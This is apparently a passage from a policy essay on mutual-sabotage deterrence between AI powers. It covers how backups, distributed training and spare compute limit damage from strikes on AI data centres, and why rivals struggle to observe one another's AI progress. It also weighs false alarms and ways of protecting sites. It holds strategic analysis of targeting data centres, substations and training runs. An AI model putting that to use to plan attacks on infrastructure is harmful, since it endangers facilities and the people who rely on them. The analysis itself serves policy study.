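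Iraq's response to the attack on Osirak is a warning about how other victims might react. Private companies do most of the leading AI research in the United States, and they publish some of it and sell the results. If the US government discovered that China had sabotaged them, it could move the best researchers and chips into a secret, heavily guarded national project. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to prevent such a crash programme. Sabotage would probably speed up American work less than the Osirak attack sped up Iraq's, because the companies are already working about as fast as they can, but China would know less about the new project than it had known about the companies' research.

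## How far copies of software limit the damage from an attack

Iran kept most of its enriched uranium through two bombing campaigns, probably because it had moved some of the cylinders into tunnels beforehand. An AI laboratory can protect its most valuable possessions much more easily because they are files. It can copy a model's weights to another continent in under an hour, and the weights would then survive the bombing of the original data centre. But the laboratory cannot copy the chips it needs to use those weights.

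### What a backup saves

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A ten-gigabit-per-second link can transfer that in about 27 minutes. Published models are of a similar size. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but stores them at a little over half a byte each, so its files total about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The same link would transfer them in about 21 minutes.

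An unfinished training run takes up more space because the developer has to save more than the weights. It also needs a more precise copy of them and the running averages that the software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight next. With common settings these add about 12 bytes per parameter, so the full state of a trillion-parameter run is about 14 terabytes and takes just over three hours to send. Developers already save such states regularly because chips often fail. A developer that also sent one to a distant site every day would lose little more than a day's training if the original site burned down.

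Code takes up very little space, and even the training text is small enough to copy to another site. Thirty trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models learn from, would fill about 120 terabytes and take 27 hours to send at 10 gigabits per second. Researchers carry much of the remaining knowledge in their heads, and few of them work inside a data centre.

A strike can destroy chips, cooling and power equipment, and any data stored only at that site. A laboratory might lose the last few hours of training or the results of a recent experiment, and a cloud company might lose a customer's only copy of its accounts.

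Backups protect less well against hackers than against bombs. If a saboteur starts corrupting a training run on day 20 and the developer notices on day 50, the backups made in between are corrupted too. The developer has to return to a backup from before day 20, if it kept one, and repeat 30 days of work. An intruder might also delete any backups that the network can reach, so at least one copy needs to be offline. Keeping a hundred daily backups would take 1.4 petabytes of storage, a small expense for a company that buys hundreds of thousands of chips.

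A surviving copy is also much less useful than a surviving missile, because it needs chips to run. A submarine that escapes a first strike carries everything it needs to retaliate, which is why Wohlstetter cared so much about survival. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips in its configuration for serving the model and says most people who hold it can't run it. A few surviving missiles may be enough to deter an enemy, but a few surviving racks of chips could do only a little of a laboratory's work. However, a copy can run on borrowed chips.

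### A training run that loses some of its sites

An invented example shows how much delay an attack might cause. A developer plans a 100-day training run on five equal sites, and on day 50 an attacker destroys two of them. The developer has a current backup, and the other three sites can share the work. The remaining 50 days of training now take 50 × 5/3, or 83 days, so the run finishes 33 days late. More generally,

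delay = (T − t) × f / (1 − f)

where T is the planned length of the run, t is the day of the attack and f is the fraction of the compute destroyed. The delay grows much faster than the number of sites lost. Losing one site of the five would cost about 13 days, and losing four would cost 200.

If all the chips were at one site and took nine months to replace, the run would stop for about 270 days and finish on day 370. Without a backup elsewhere, the developer would also have to repeat the first 50 days.

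| | With a current backup elsewhere | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Five sites, two destroyed | 33 days late | 117 days late |
| One site, destroyed | 270 days late | 320 days late |

In this example, a backup saves 84 days for the developer with five sites and 50 days for the developer with one. Spreading the chips across five sites saves more than 200 days with or without a backup, but it takes years of planning, while a company can arrange a backup in an afternoon.

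The nine months matter only if the developer can't find chips elsewhere. If it could take over a cloud company's machines within 30 days, even the single-site run would finish only 30 days late. If the developer with five sites replaced the two lost ones after 30 days, its delay would fall from 33 days to 12. An attacker therefore has to consider all the compute the victim could obtain, including chips now used to answer customers' questions.

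The example also favors the defender by assuming that the three remaining sites take over the work immediately and that the attacker doesn't strike them later.

### What Amazon's and Yandex's customers got back

The attacks of 2026 tested backups and spare capacity, though mostly on ordinary business data. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon gave up in September on recovering data that customers had kept only in its Bahrain region or only in one particular zone of its three in the Emirates. Amazon was still working on the other two Emirati zones.

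A copy in a second zone may not be enough protection against an enemy who attacks several zones in one campaign. Some customers may have thought it was enough because fires and power failures seldom affect two zones at once. If each of three zones had, say, an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance that two or more would fail in the same year would be about 3 in 10,000, but failures caused by a single campaign are not independent. Amazon said in a status update, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

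After the first zone in Amazon's Bahrain region failed in March, Amazon advised customers there to move to other regions. Most had done so before disruption to a second zone took the whole region offline in April. An attack on both zones at once would have disrupted many more customers.

Yandex customers who had used its backup tools lost no data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Yandex now turns backups on by default for new virtual machines, though customers can switch them off. It has not disclosed how many customers lost data, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*.

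Backups did not keep Yandex's services running after the strike on Vladimir. More than 80 of its cloud services had problems, including the interface through which developers use its language model, YandexGPT, according to UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026). Yandex was short of working servers, but there is no sign that it lost the model itself.

Amazon could offer its customers working data centres in other countries. Yandex ran its whole cloud from only four data centres and had planned to put new capacity near its Vladimir site because short distances keep connections fast, according to Centrum.cz's *Drony ochromily ruský Google Yandex, lidé přestali vidět peníze na účtech*. After the strikes, Yandex advised its clients to consider hosting elsewhere.

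A source familiar with Yandex's systems, quoted in UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, said that losing one data centre need not be critical, but losing two causes serious problems and losing three could endanger the core services. The arithmetic supports this, because if four equal sites share the work, losing one raises the load on each remaining site by a third, losing two doubles it, and losing three quadruples it.

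An AI laboratory would probably recover its files more easily than these customers did, since it knows which ones matter and can afford several copies. Replacing its compute would be harder. A shop's database may need only a few servers, which a cloud company can supply immediately from another region. A laboratory whose largest site burned down might need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and most companies with that many are already using them.

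### Whether training can continue across distant sites

The 33-day delay depends on whether distant sites can share one training run. The standard method makes this difficult because all the chips exchange results after every small step, so slow connections hold up the whole run and a single broken chip can stop it.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, by Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues at Google (2026), describes an alternative that divides the chips into groups, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the training data. Each group trains independently and regularly sends parts of its updated model to a central program. The program merges them, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the result. It waits briefly for slow groups but can continue with an update from only one group. If a group drops out, the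 others keep training, and when it returns it copies the current state from one of them.

Douillard and colleagues tested this in simulations of chip breakdowns. The hardest comparison had 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight groups, the chips spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent under an older method that drops broken chips but keeps all the others in step. The resulting models were about equally good, averaging 69.8 and 69.7 on tests of text.

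Several features of the method would help after an attack. It needs about a hundredth of the network capacity, so the groups can be far apart. They can also use different generations of chips, so a developer could replace lost chips with older ones. Extra groups can join partway through a run. When the researchers quadrupled the number of groups for part of a run, training took 62 per cent of the usual time and the model was no worse.

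These results are encouraging, but they are far from showing that a leading laboratory could lose a data centre with little disruption. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of a trillion-parameter model. The simulated failures hit chips at random and most of those chips soon came back, whereas a missile would disable a whole site for months. The central program could also be attacked, though it runs on ordinary processors and would be fairly cheap to duplicate.

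Google seems to have the most experience with training models across several data centres. *xAI's Colossus 2*, an industry analysis, calls the company the master of it. China opened a computing network that links 40 cities in December 2025, and Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* relays a claim that the network achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. This is much weaker evidence of experience, because it doesn't show that anyone has trained a leading model on the network.

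### How concentrated the chips are

Epoch AI, a research group that studies data centres from satellite images and permits, tracks 99 AI sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five largest together have 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 per cent of the total. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 8 per cent. Destroying one data centre would therefore make little difference to the world's AI compute.

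Losing one site could matter a great deal to a single company. Epoch AI estimates each site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. It estimates that at the end of May 2026 Google had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents across 13 tracked sites, with only 19 per cent at the largest, while Meta had 82 per cent of its tracked capacity at one site, Prometheus.

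If each company were halfway through a 100-day run that used all of this capacity, losing its largest site would delay Google by about 12 days and Meta by more than 220, unless Meta found replacements sooner. No company devotes all its chips to one run, and Epoch AI's list leaves out many smaller sites. Meta was also due to open three more large sites in June, so it is probably less exposed now. But the comparison shows why the same kind of attack could set back one company much more than another, even if they had similar software and backups.

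Yandex had partly dispersed its three supercomputers. Two were at Sasovo, although a source quoted by CNews said the machines work independently and don't have to be in the same place. Yandex says all three survived. No backup could have replaced them, so their survival depended on luck or on the drones hitting something else.

### How long replacements take

In good conditions, a company can build a very large site within months. *xAI's Colossus 2* reports that Colossus 1, in Memphis, was built from scratch in 122 days. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, also in Memphis, went from no computing capacity in February 2025 to the equivalent of 280,000 H100s in October. It is therefore cautious to assume that a rich American company with suppliers ready to deliver would need nine months to build such a site.

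The companies whose data centres were hit in 2026 have not matched this. Replacement equipment for Yandex could take up to six months to arrive, and people in the Russian market thought it nearly impossible to get large numbers of servers before the end of the year, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones*. Amazon can buy chips freely, but six months after the strikes it still had no date for reopening in the Gulf, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Amazon may have been slow partly because Iran could attack the rebuilt data centres.

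Power equipment may take longer to replace than chips. Manufacturers build most large transformers to order, and utilities have often waited two years or more for one. An attacker might therefore disrupt a data center for longer by destroying its substation than by destroying some of its chips. The owner can reduce this risk by storing spare transformers or generating its own power.

The industry's growth makes up for losses quickly. Worldwide AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, growth would replace the loss of Colossus 2, roughly 8 per cent of the total, in about a month, and the loss of the five largest sites in about four. The new chips would belong to whoever had ordered them, though a government at war might redirect some to the company that had lost its own.

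China would take longer to recover. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire 2028 domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. But Chinese sites contain less for an attacker to destroy. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

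### Capabilities that have already spread

An attacker might care less about delaying one company than about keeping a rival country from getting a capability. Preventing that becomes very difficult once someone has published a model that is nearly as good.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, has measured how far models with published weights lag behind the best closed ones, which customers can use only through their developers' services. Raschka finds when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a fixed index of benchmarks. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, gives the results. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Most of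 the open models Raschka studied were two to six months behind at release.

If an attack had somehow erased every closed model that day, anyone with enough chips could still have run a model about as good as the best public one from the start of September. The attack would have destroyed a three-month lead and anything the laboratories had not yet released.

Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, so public benchmarks probably make open models look closer than they are in practice.

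The cost of using a given capability is falling too. In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark had fallen by 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, reported in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

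A country that lost most of its data centres might therefore be able to do the same work with the rest before long. If it lost four-fifths of its servers, it would need the cost of that work to fall fivefold. Recovery would almost certainly take longer than the seven and a half months or so implied by a 13-fold fall each year, because part of the fall comes from newer chips and part may come from competition between sellers, neither of which would make the surviving chips do more work. The fall also slows with time, from 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches a score to 32 per cent two years later. Emberson and Roodman caution that developers may train models specifically for the tests.

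However, the newest capabilities are becoming more expensive to create. The cost of training a leading model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to separate Epoch AI research described in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. An attacker can do little about last year's capabilities, which run on ever fewer chips and exist in thousands of copies. But an attack on the largest data centres could still delay next year's capabilities, which depend on them.

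### When a short delay is enough

Hendrycks and Khoja could accept all of this and still argue that delay matters, because they think a lead of a few months could be decisive once AI starts improving itself. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was about six months behind the best closed models. That was a smaller gap than earlier Chinese models had, but Mowshowitz added that "the months are denser now", meaning that more progress happens each month than before.

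A delay of fixed length sets a laboratory back further as research speeds up. If AI made research ten times faster, as Hendrycks and colleagues consider possible, a laboratory that stopped for 33 days would lose as much progress as it now makes in 330. Repairs would probably not speed up as much, because contractors would still have to pour concrete and factories would still have to make chips. Physical damage that a laboratory can recover from today might therefore leave it too far behind to catch up once research is faster.

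Whether the attacker overtakes the victim depends on how far ahead the victim was and how long the attack delays it. A victim that was three months ahead still leads by almost two months after a delay of 33 days, so the attacker has risked a war without taking the lead. If the victim had only one site and loses nine months, it falls six months behind.

Even then the attacker may gain less than it expects, because followers learn from leaders. Suppose half of the attacker's speed came from copying the victim's models and ideas, and it had nothing new to copy once the victim stopped. In nine months the attacker would make only four and a half months' progress and end up six weeks ahead instead of six months.

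Other laboratories in the victim's country may also limit the damage. If the second-best American company were one month behind the leader, destroying the leader's data centres would set the United States back by only a month. To gain more, China would have to attack several companies' sites at roughly the same time, and Washington would find it hard to treat that as limited sabotage. China would also have to know how much spare compute each company had available, which a company expecting an attack would have good reason to hide.

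## Whether rivals can see what to attack and when

A government that wants to stop a dangerous AI project and leave harmless ones alone needs to know where the project's compute is, what the chips are doing, and how close the project is to a dangerous capability. In an ordinary war, the location may be enough. Ukraine caused outages by setting fire to Yandex's servers, and it did not need to know what they were computing.

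### Finding the compute and guessing its use

Large data centres are easy to spot, and Epoch AI tracks them using public information. An analyst can estimate a site's electricity supply from its cooling equipment and substation, and the supply limits how many chips the site can run.

An owner who wanted to hide a large cluster would probably have to break it up. An Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them on one campus need about 140 megawatts. If the chips were spread over a hundred buildings, each building would need 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a thousand American homes, and might look like a warehouse from above. Training methods that work across distant sites make this more practical, as do falling hardware needs. The owner would still leave a trail of chip orders, electricity bills, fast network connections and employees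 who knew what the buildings were for, but a rival would need spies or informants to follow it.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A campus looks the same from above whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, and Yandex switches some servers from one to the other every evening. Sarah Kreps, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that patterns of energy use could help outsiders verify what developers are doing. Customers' demand rises and falls with the time of day, while a long training run draws power around the clock. But a developer could disguise the pattern by filling quiet hours with other work. The method would also be poor at detecting a recursion, the fully automated AI research that Hendrycks and Khoja treat as a red line, because much of that research would consist of running many copies of an existing model, which uses electricity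 much as serving customers does.

Kreps points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count. The progress that matters is in datasets, private code and closed computing clusters. A laboratory that found a much more efficient way to train a model could use it in the same building, on the same chips, with no change visible from outside.

### Arnold's objection and the reply

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that MAIM works only if governments can observe each other's AI development closely, and that they probably can't. The essay, published on 14 August 2025, five months after the original MAIM paper, is the fullest statement of this problem. Jason Ross Arnold is a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University who has written books on government secrecy.

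Arnold thinks MAIM relies too much on counting chips, data centres and compute, when new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. The main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which unsettled financial markets in January 2025 because the company had built it with far less money and equipment than American laboratories used. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

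The example is good evidence that governments misjudge progress, but weaker evidence that they can't see it. DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published a technical report on the underlying model in December, so anyone who followed these releases had some warning. Arnold's advice to watch more indicators would have helped here, but would help much less against a laboratory that published nothing.

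Rapid progress makes the problem worse, because a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals clearly understood what had happened. Each government would know this about the other, and Arnold describes how that could lead a country to strike even if it was not ahead. If its leaders expected a rival to attack as soon as the rival thought they were close to superintelligence, they might decide to attack first.

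There are also many laboratories to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen working on leading models in the United States and several more in allied European countries. China may have the easier task, because security at American laboratories is lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, which foreign analysts can download and test. If Arnold is right that China has the easier task, Washington is more likely than Beijing to act on a mistaken picture of its rival.

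Better spying would not simply solve this, because a spy who can measure a laboratory's progress can usually steal its methods too. The victim cannot tell whether the intruder only wanted reassurance. A government might also spread false information to make its project look less advanced and avoid sabotage. If a rival discovered the deception, it would have reason to distrust every later sign that the project was harmless.

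In their reply on 22 September, Hendrycks and Khoja blamed the race itself for poor visibility and the other dangers. They propose verification as a remedy, including checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, and describe the research on these methods as early but promising.

MAIM can deter a bid for superintelligence only if a rival believes that dangerous work will bring sabotage and ordinary work won't. If a saboteur can't tell the two apart, the rival has little reason to choose ordinary work. Abandoning MAIM would not improve anyone's intelligence, and a frightened government would still have to guess, but that doesn't show that MAIM would work as a deterrent.

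Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, but the threat is reasonably safe only once inspections are working. Arnold objects that AI-assisted verification does not exist yet and may arrive too late. Until it arrives, governments could threaten sabotage but would lack the information needed to use the threat well.

The months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to last may also leave less time than they think. If it takes six months, and a rival needs three to notice it, one to confirm it and one to prepare an attack, only one month remains for a warning, a negotiation or a second attempt if the attack fails. Arnold's argument therefore seems stronger for the next few years, although he offers no alternative to MAIM. The essay ends by asking for more indicators and clearer thresholds, which Hendrycks and Khoja also want.

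### Why inspectors would see too much

Inspections are an obvious way to improve visibility, and they have worked fairly well for nuclear energy. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why they expect inspections to work less well for AI, which they place in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control.

The idea comes from Vaynman and Volpe's earlier comparison of weapon technologies, *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, but they argue that this prevents arms control agreements only when it limits the information states can safely obtain about each other. That depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and on how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces.

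Warships look different from cargo ships, so a rival can count them from a distance. Nuclear technology is less obvious from outside, so inspectors have to enter the plants. But the plants form a small, separate industry, so a country can let inspectors in without giving away much else, such as information about its tanks or aircraft.

The same AI model might plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army, and a rival could not tell which by looking at the building that houses it. An inspector would need to examine the code, the training data and how the owner uses the model, which would expose trade secrets and possibly weaknesses in weapons that rely on similar software. Even a government with nothing to hide would have good reason to refuse such an inspection, so the rival would learn almost nothing from a refusal.

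Vaynman and Volpe think that governments could make the military version of an AI system easier to recognise by running it on separate hardware and isolated networks, or by adding technical markers that inspectors could check. They cite long-range missiles and space rockets as a Cold War precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed the two in similar ways, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets stayed above ground. Military planners made the change to help the missiles survive an attack, but it also made them easy to tell apart from the rockets.

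Separate hardware might work for AI in drones or missiles. It would be much less useful for spotting a bid for superintelligence, because a laboratory with no military customers could begin a recursion. A rival would want to know how far the civilian research has got, but the evidence for that is what the laboratory most wants to keep from competitors. Vaynman and Volpe are less worried about this because they assume that companies will publicise their breakthroughs, but they warn that a visible commercial industry could hide secret military work.

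### What outsiders could see at Anthropic

A test of that assumption came in November 2026. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent about 11 weeks studying internal data that Anthropic provided, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had invited METR to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR received test scores for unreleased models, records of computing efficiency and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

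METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes these findings and notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Tracking AI companies is METR's job, so a foreign ministry would probably have been surprised too.

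METR was confident that the change did not come from faster growth in training compute, so an analyst with a perfect satellite record of Anthropic's data centres could not have detected it by counting chips.

Rivals would not have been able to judge progress reliably from the models on sale either. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

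Anthropic's public account was incomplete. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A reader of the public version would have come away more certain that the company was still below two, though the numerical difference is tiny. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

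METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative before the public saw it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the same reason in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

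Vaynman and Volpe describe a very similar difficulty. The evidence that would show outsiders how close Anthropic is to automated research would also help a competitor automate its own. Anthropic had invited METR in and was trying to be fairly open, whereas a Chinese inspector would be asking for the same evidence on behalf of Anthropic's rivals.

METR had extensive access but was still unsure. Much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and its view of what might slow further progress changed several times as it received more detail. A spy who copied everything METR saw might be just as unsure how close Anthropic was to a recursion. Anthropic's managers might be unsure too, which makes it hard for a government to promise a rival that its companies will stop short of one.

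However, foreign intelligence agencies may know what a company withholds from the public. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have defences suited to stopping criminal gangs rather than leading spy agencies, so China could conceivably have obtained the full report. The Chinese government would then know more about Anthropic than American citizens do. No assessment comparable to METR's is publicly available for a Chinese laboratory.

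### How hiding can provoke an attack

A laboratory that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its progress, but a rival may attack because it can't see what the laboratory is doing.

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) find the same danger in arms programmes that a state might finish in secret. Monteiro notes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that economic growth alone rarely causes such a large and rapid shift in the balance of power, so decisions to arm matter more than slow trends in population or wealth.

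A simplified example shows how a government can still go to war after its spies find nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival has a secret programme that would do the government 100 units of harm. An attack would certainly stop the programme but would itself do the government 10 units of harm, so attacking makes sense if the chance is above 10 per cent. The government's spies look for the programme and find nothing.

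| Chance that the spies would find a real programme | Chance of a programme after they find nothing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 15 per cent | Attack |
| 95 per cent | 2 per cent | Wait |

In the first case the government attacks even though the odds are almost six to one that there is nothing to destroy, and better intelligence would have prevented the attack. If the cost of attacking fell from 10 to 1, the government would also attack in the second case, when the rival is almost certainly innocent. Debs and Monteiro reach a related result in their full model: the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that isn't arming. This is worrying for AI because hidden cyberattacks may be much cheaper than an invasion.

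Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The team that searched the country after the invasion found that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein had reasons to leave doubt about his weapons. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the United States.

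Iraq had also misled foreign intelligence in the opposite direction before the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States missed much of the covert nuclear programme that followed the attack on Osirak. Having underestimated Iraq once, American analysts were slow to accept in 2002 that they might be finding no evidence of weapons because Iraq had none.

The case fits the theory in that the United States attacked on ambiguous evidence against a country that wasn't building a bomb. It fits less well in that the Bush administration could have waited for more inspections but chose not to. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by early March 2003 they had reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. David Lake, another political scientist, has argued that biased judgement explains the war better than rational calculation does. If Lake is right, greater openness about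 AI would help only if the rival's leaders were willing to believe what they saw.

Uncertainty can also make leaders wait. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a formal study of shifts in power, considers states that must estimate future shifts from past and present strength. It finds that these shifts can still cause war, but that models which assume states can foresee them predict too much war.

The earlier two-period model illustrates why. If war reduces its payoff by 0.1, a declining state whose odds of winning will certainly fall from 0.7 to 0.2 gains 1.3 by attacking and at most 1.1 by waiting. Now suppose there is an even chance that its odds won't fall at all. A later war would be worth 0.6 if the odds hold and 0.1 if they fall, or 0.35 on average. Waiting could then be worth as much as 1.35, which is more than the 1.3 from attacking, so the state waits.

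The two studies' conclusions differ mainly because they involve different kinds of uncertainty. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a state doesn't know what its rival has secretly decided, whereas in the other study it doesn't know how its relative power will develop. A government watching a rival's AI programme would be unsure of both. It might doubt that superintelligence is possible and also suspect that the rival is secretly trying to build it. Doubt about the technology gives the government a reason to wait, unless it expects to lose so much if its rival succeeded that even a small chance of this seems intolerable.

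Concealment can therefore protect a project while putting the country in more danger. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance of attacking an open project and would succeed 80 per cent of the time, so the project has an 8 per cent chance of being destroyed. If the owner hides the project, the rival becomes more suspicious and its chance of attacking rises to 30 per cent, but an attack would succeed only 20 per cent of the time because the right target is hard to find. The risk to the project falls to 6 per cent, while the risk of an attack on the country triples. Given these numbers, a laboratory's managers might choose secrecy even though their government should not. A rival that can't find the project might also bomb the data centres it can find.

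Kreps describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a country that reveals its progress loses ground to a rival that hides its own. Kreps suggests that countries reveal their progress in small steps that the other side can check, which would limit how much either could lose by going first.

### False alarms

An intelligence agency can be good at recognising dangerous projects and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI projects are dangerous, and the agency flags 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It then flags 40 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones, so only about 30 per cent of the flagged projects are dangerous. A government that sabotaged every flagged project would attack 95 harmless ones and still miss ten dangerous ones.

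Harmless projects cause most of the alarms because there are so many of them. If only 1 per cent of projects were dangerous, the same agency would be right about a flagged project less than 8 per cent of the time. Arnold suggests that such a mistake might happen if American analysts saw China stockpiling advanced chips and concluded that it was racing ahead, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service.

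Only a few laboratories might be able to build a superintelligence, but an agency would assess them repeatedly. If it reviewed a dozen laboratories every month, it would make 144 judgements a year. With a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, it would raise about 14 false alarms in a year when nobody was doing anything dangerous.

A second, independent check with the same accuracy would help a lot. Of the 135 flagged projects, it would flag 32 of the dangerous ones and nine or ten of the harmless ones, so about 77 per cent of the projects flagged by both checks would be dangerous. But the agency would now miss 18 of the 50 dangerous projects instead of ten, and the second check would take more time. The improvement would be smaller if the checks weren't independent. If two agencies misread the same large order of chips, both would flag the same harmless project, and a third agency reading their reports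 might repeat the mistake.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, as the earlier example of a government deciding whether to bid for superintelligence shows. Winning is worth 100 to the government, being sabotaged is worth −10, and holding back is worth 40. If rivals detect 80 per cent of bids and their sabotage works 70 per cent of the time, a bid has a 56 per cent chance of failing and is worth 38.4 on average, so the government holds back. But if rivals also mistake 10 per cent of harmless programmes for bids and sabotage them with the same success rate, holding back carries a 7 per cent chance of sabotage and is worth only 36.5. The government then makes the bid, even though bids are as likely to fail as before.

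## Whether retaliation, protection or reassurance prevents attacks

A frightened rival may attack a project that threatens nobody, so a country with advanced AI can't rely on good behaviour to keep it safe. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sorts methods of preventing an attack into three approaches. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack less likely to work, "threaten and respond" makes the consequences worse for the attacker, and "reassure and reward" makes not attacking more attractive.

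In the inequality p × B > C + q × R, protection lowers p and punishment raises q or R. Reassurance lowers B, because an attacker that expects less harm from the project has less to gain by stopping it. Most governments would use all three approaches, but they can conflict. For example, a country can't fully protect its data centres if it reassures a rival by leaving them exposed.

### Protecting the sites

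A defender can shoot down incoming weapons, hide targets, harden them or keep spares. Mueller notes that hardening a data centre against missiles is very different from hardening software against hackers or employees against bribery, so doing all three would cost a country a great deal. The spending may also achieve little if it leaves a gap. Suppose an attacker has five ways to disrupt a laboratory, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, and the defender cuts four of them to 10 per cent. The attacker will use the fifth, which still works 60 per cent of the time.

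Air defence is affordable for a few very large sites, but not for all of them. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs roughly $1 billion. Placing one beside each of the world's five largest AI data centres would cost about $5 billion, modest compared with the tens of billions that a single gigawatt of AI computing can cost. Ammunition is a bigger problem. Patriot interceptors cost around $4 million each, and the manufacturer delivered only about 600 of the newest type in 2025. Firing one at each of a hundred drones worth perhaps $30,000 apiece would use up $400 million of interceptors, or two months' production, to stop a $3 million attack. Ukraine has turned to interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars and suit this task much better, though neither they nor Patriots would stop an intercontinental missile.

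A cheaper option is to copy the protection of Ukraine's power grid, where engineers have surrounded some transformers with stone-filled baskets to stop fragments and built concrete shelters around others to withstand drones. These methods would suit a data centre's substation, which may take longer to replace than the centre's chips, but they offer much less protection against a direct hit by a large missile.

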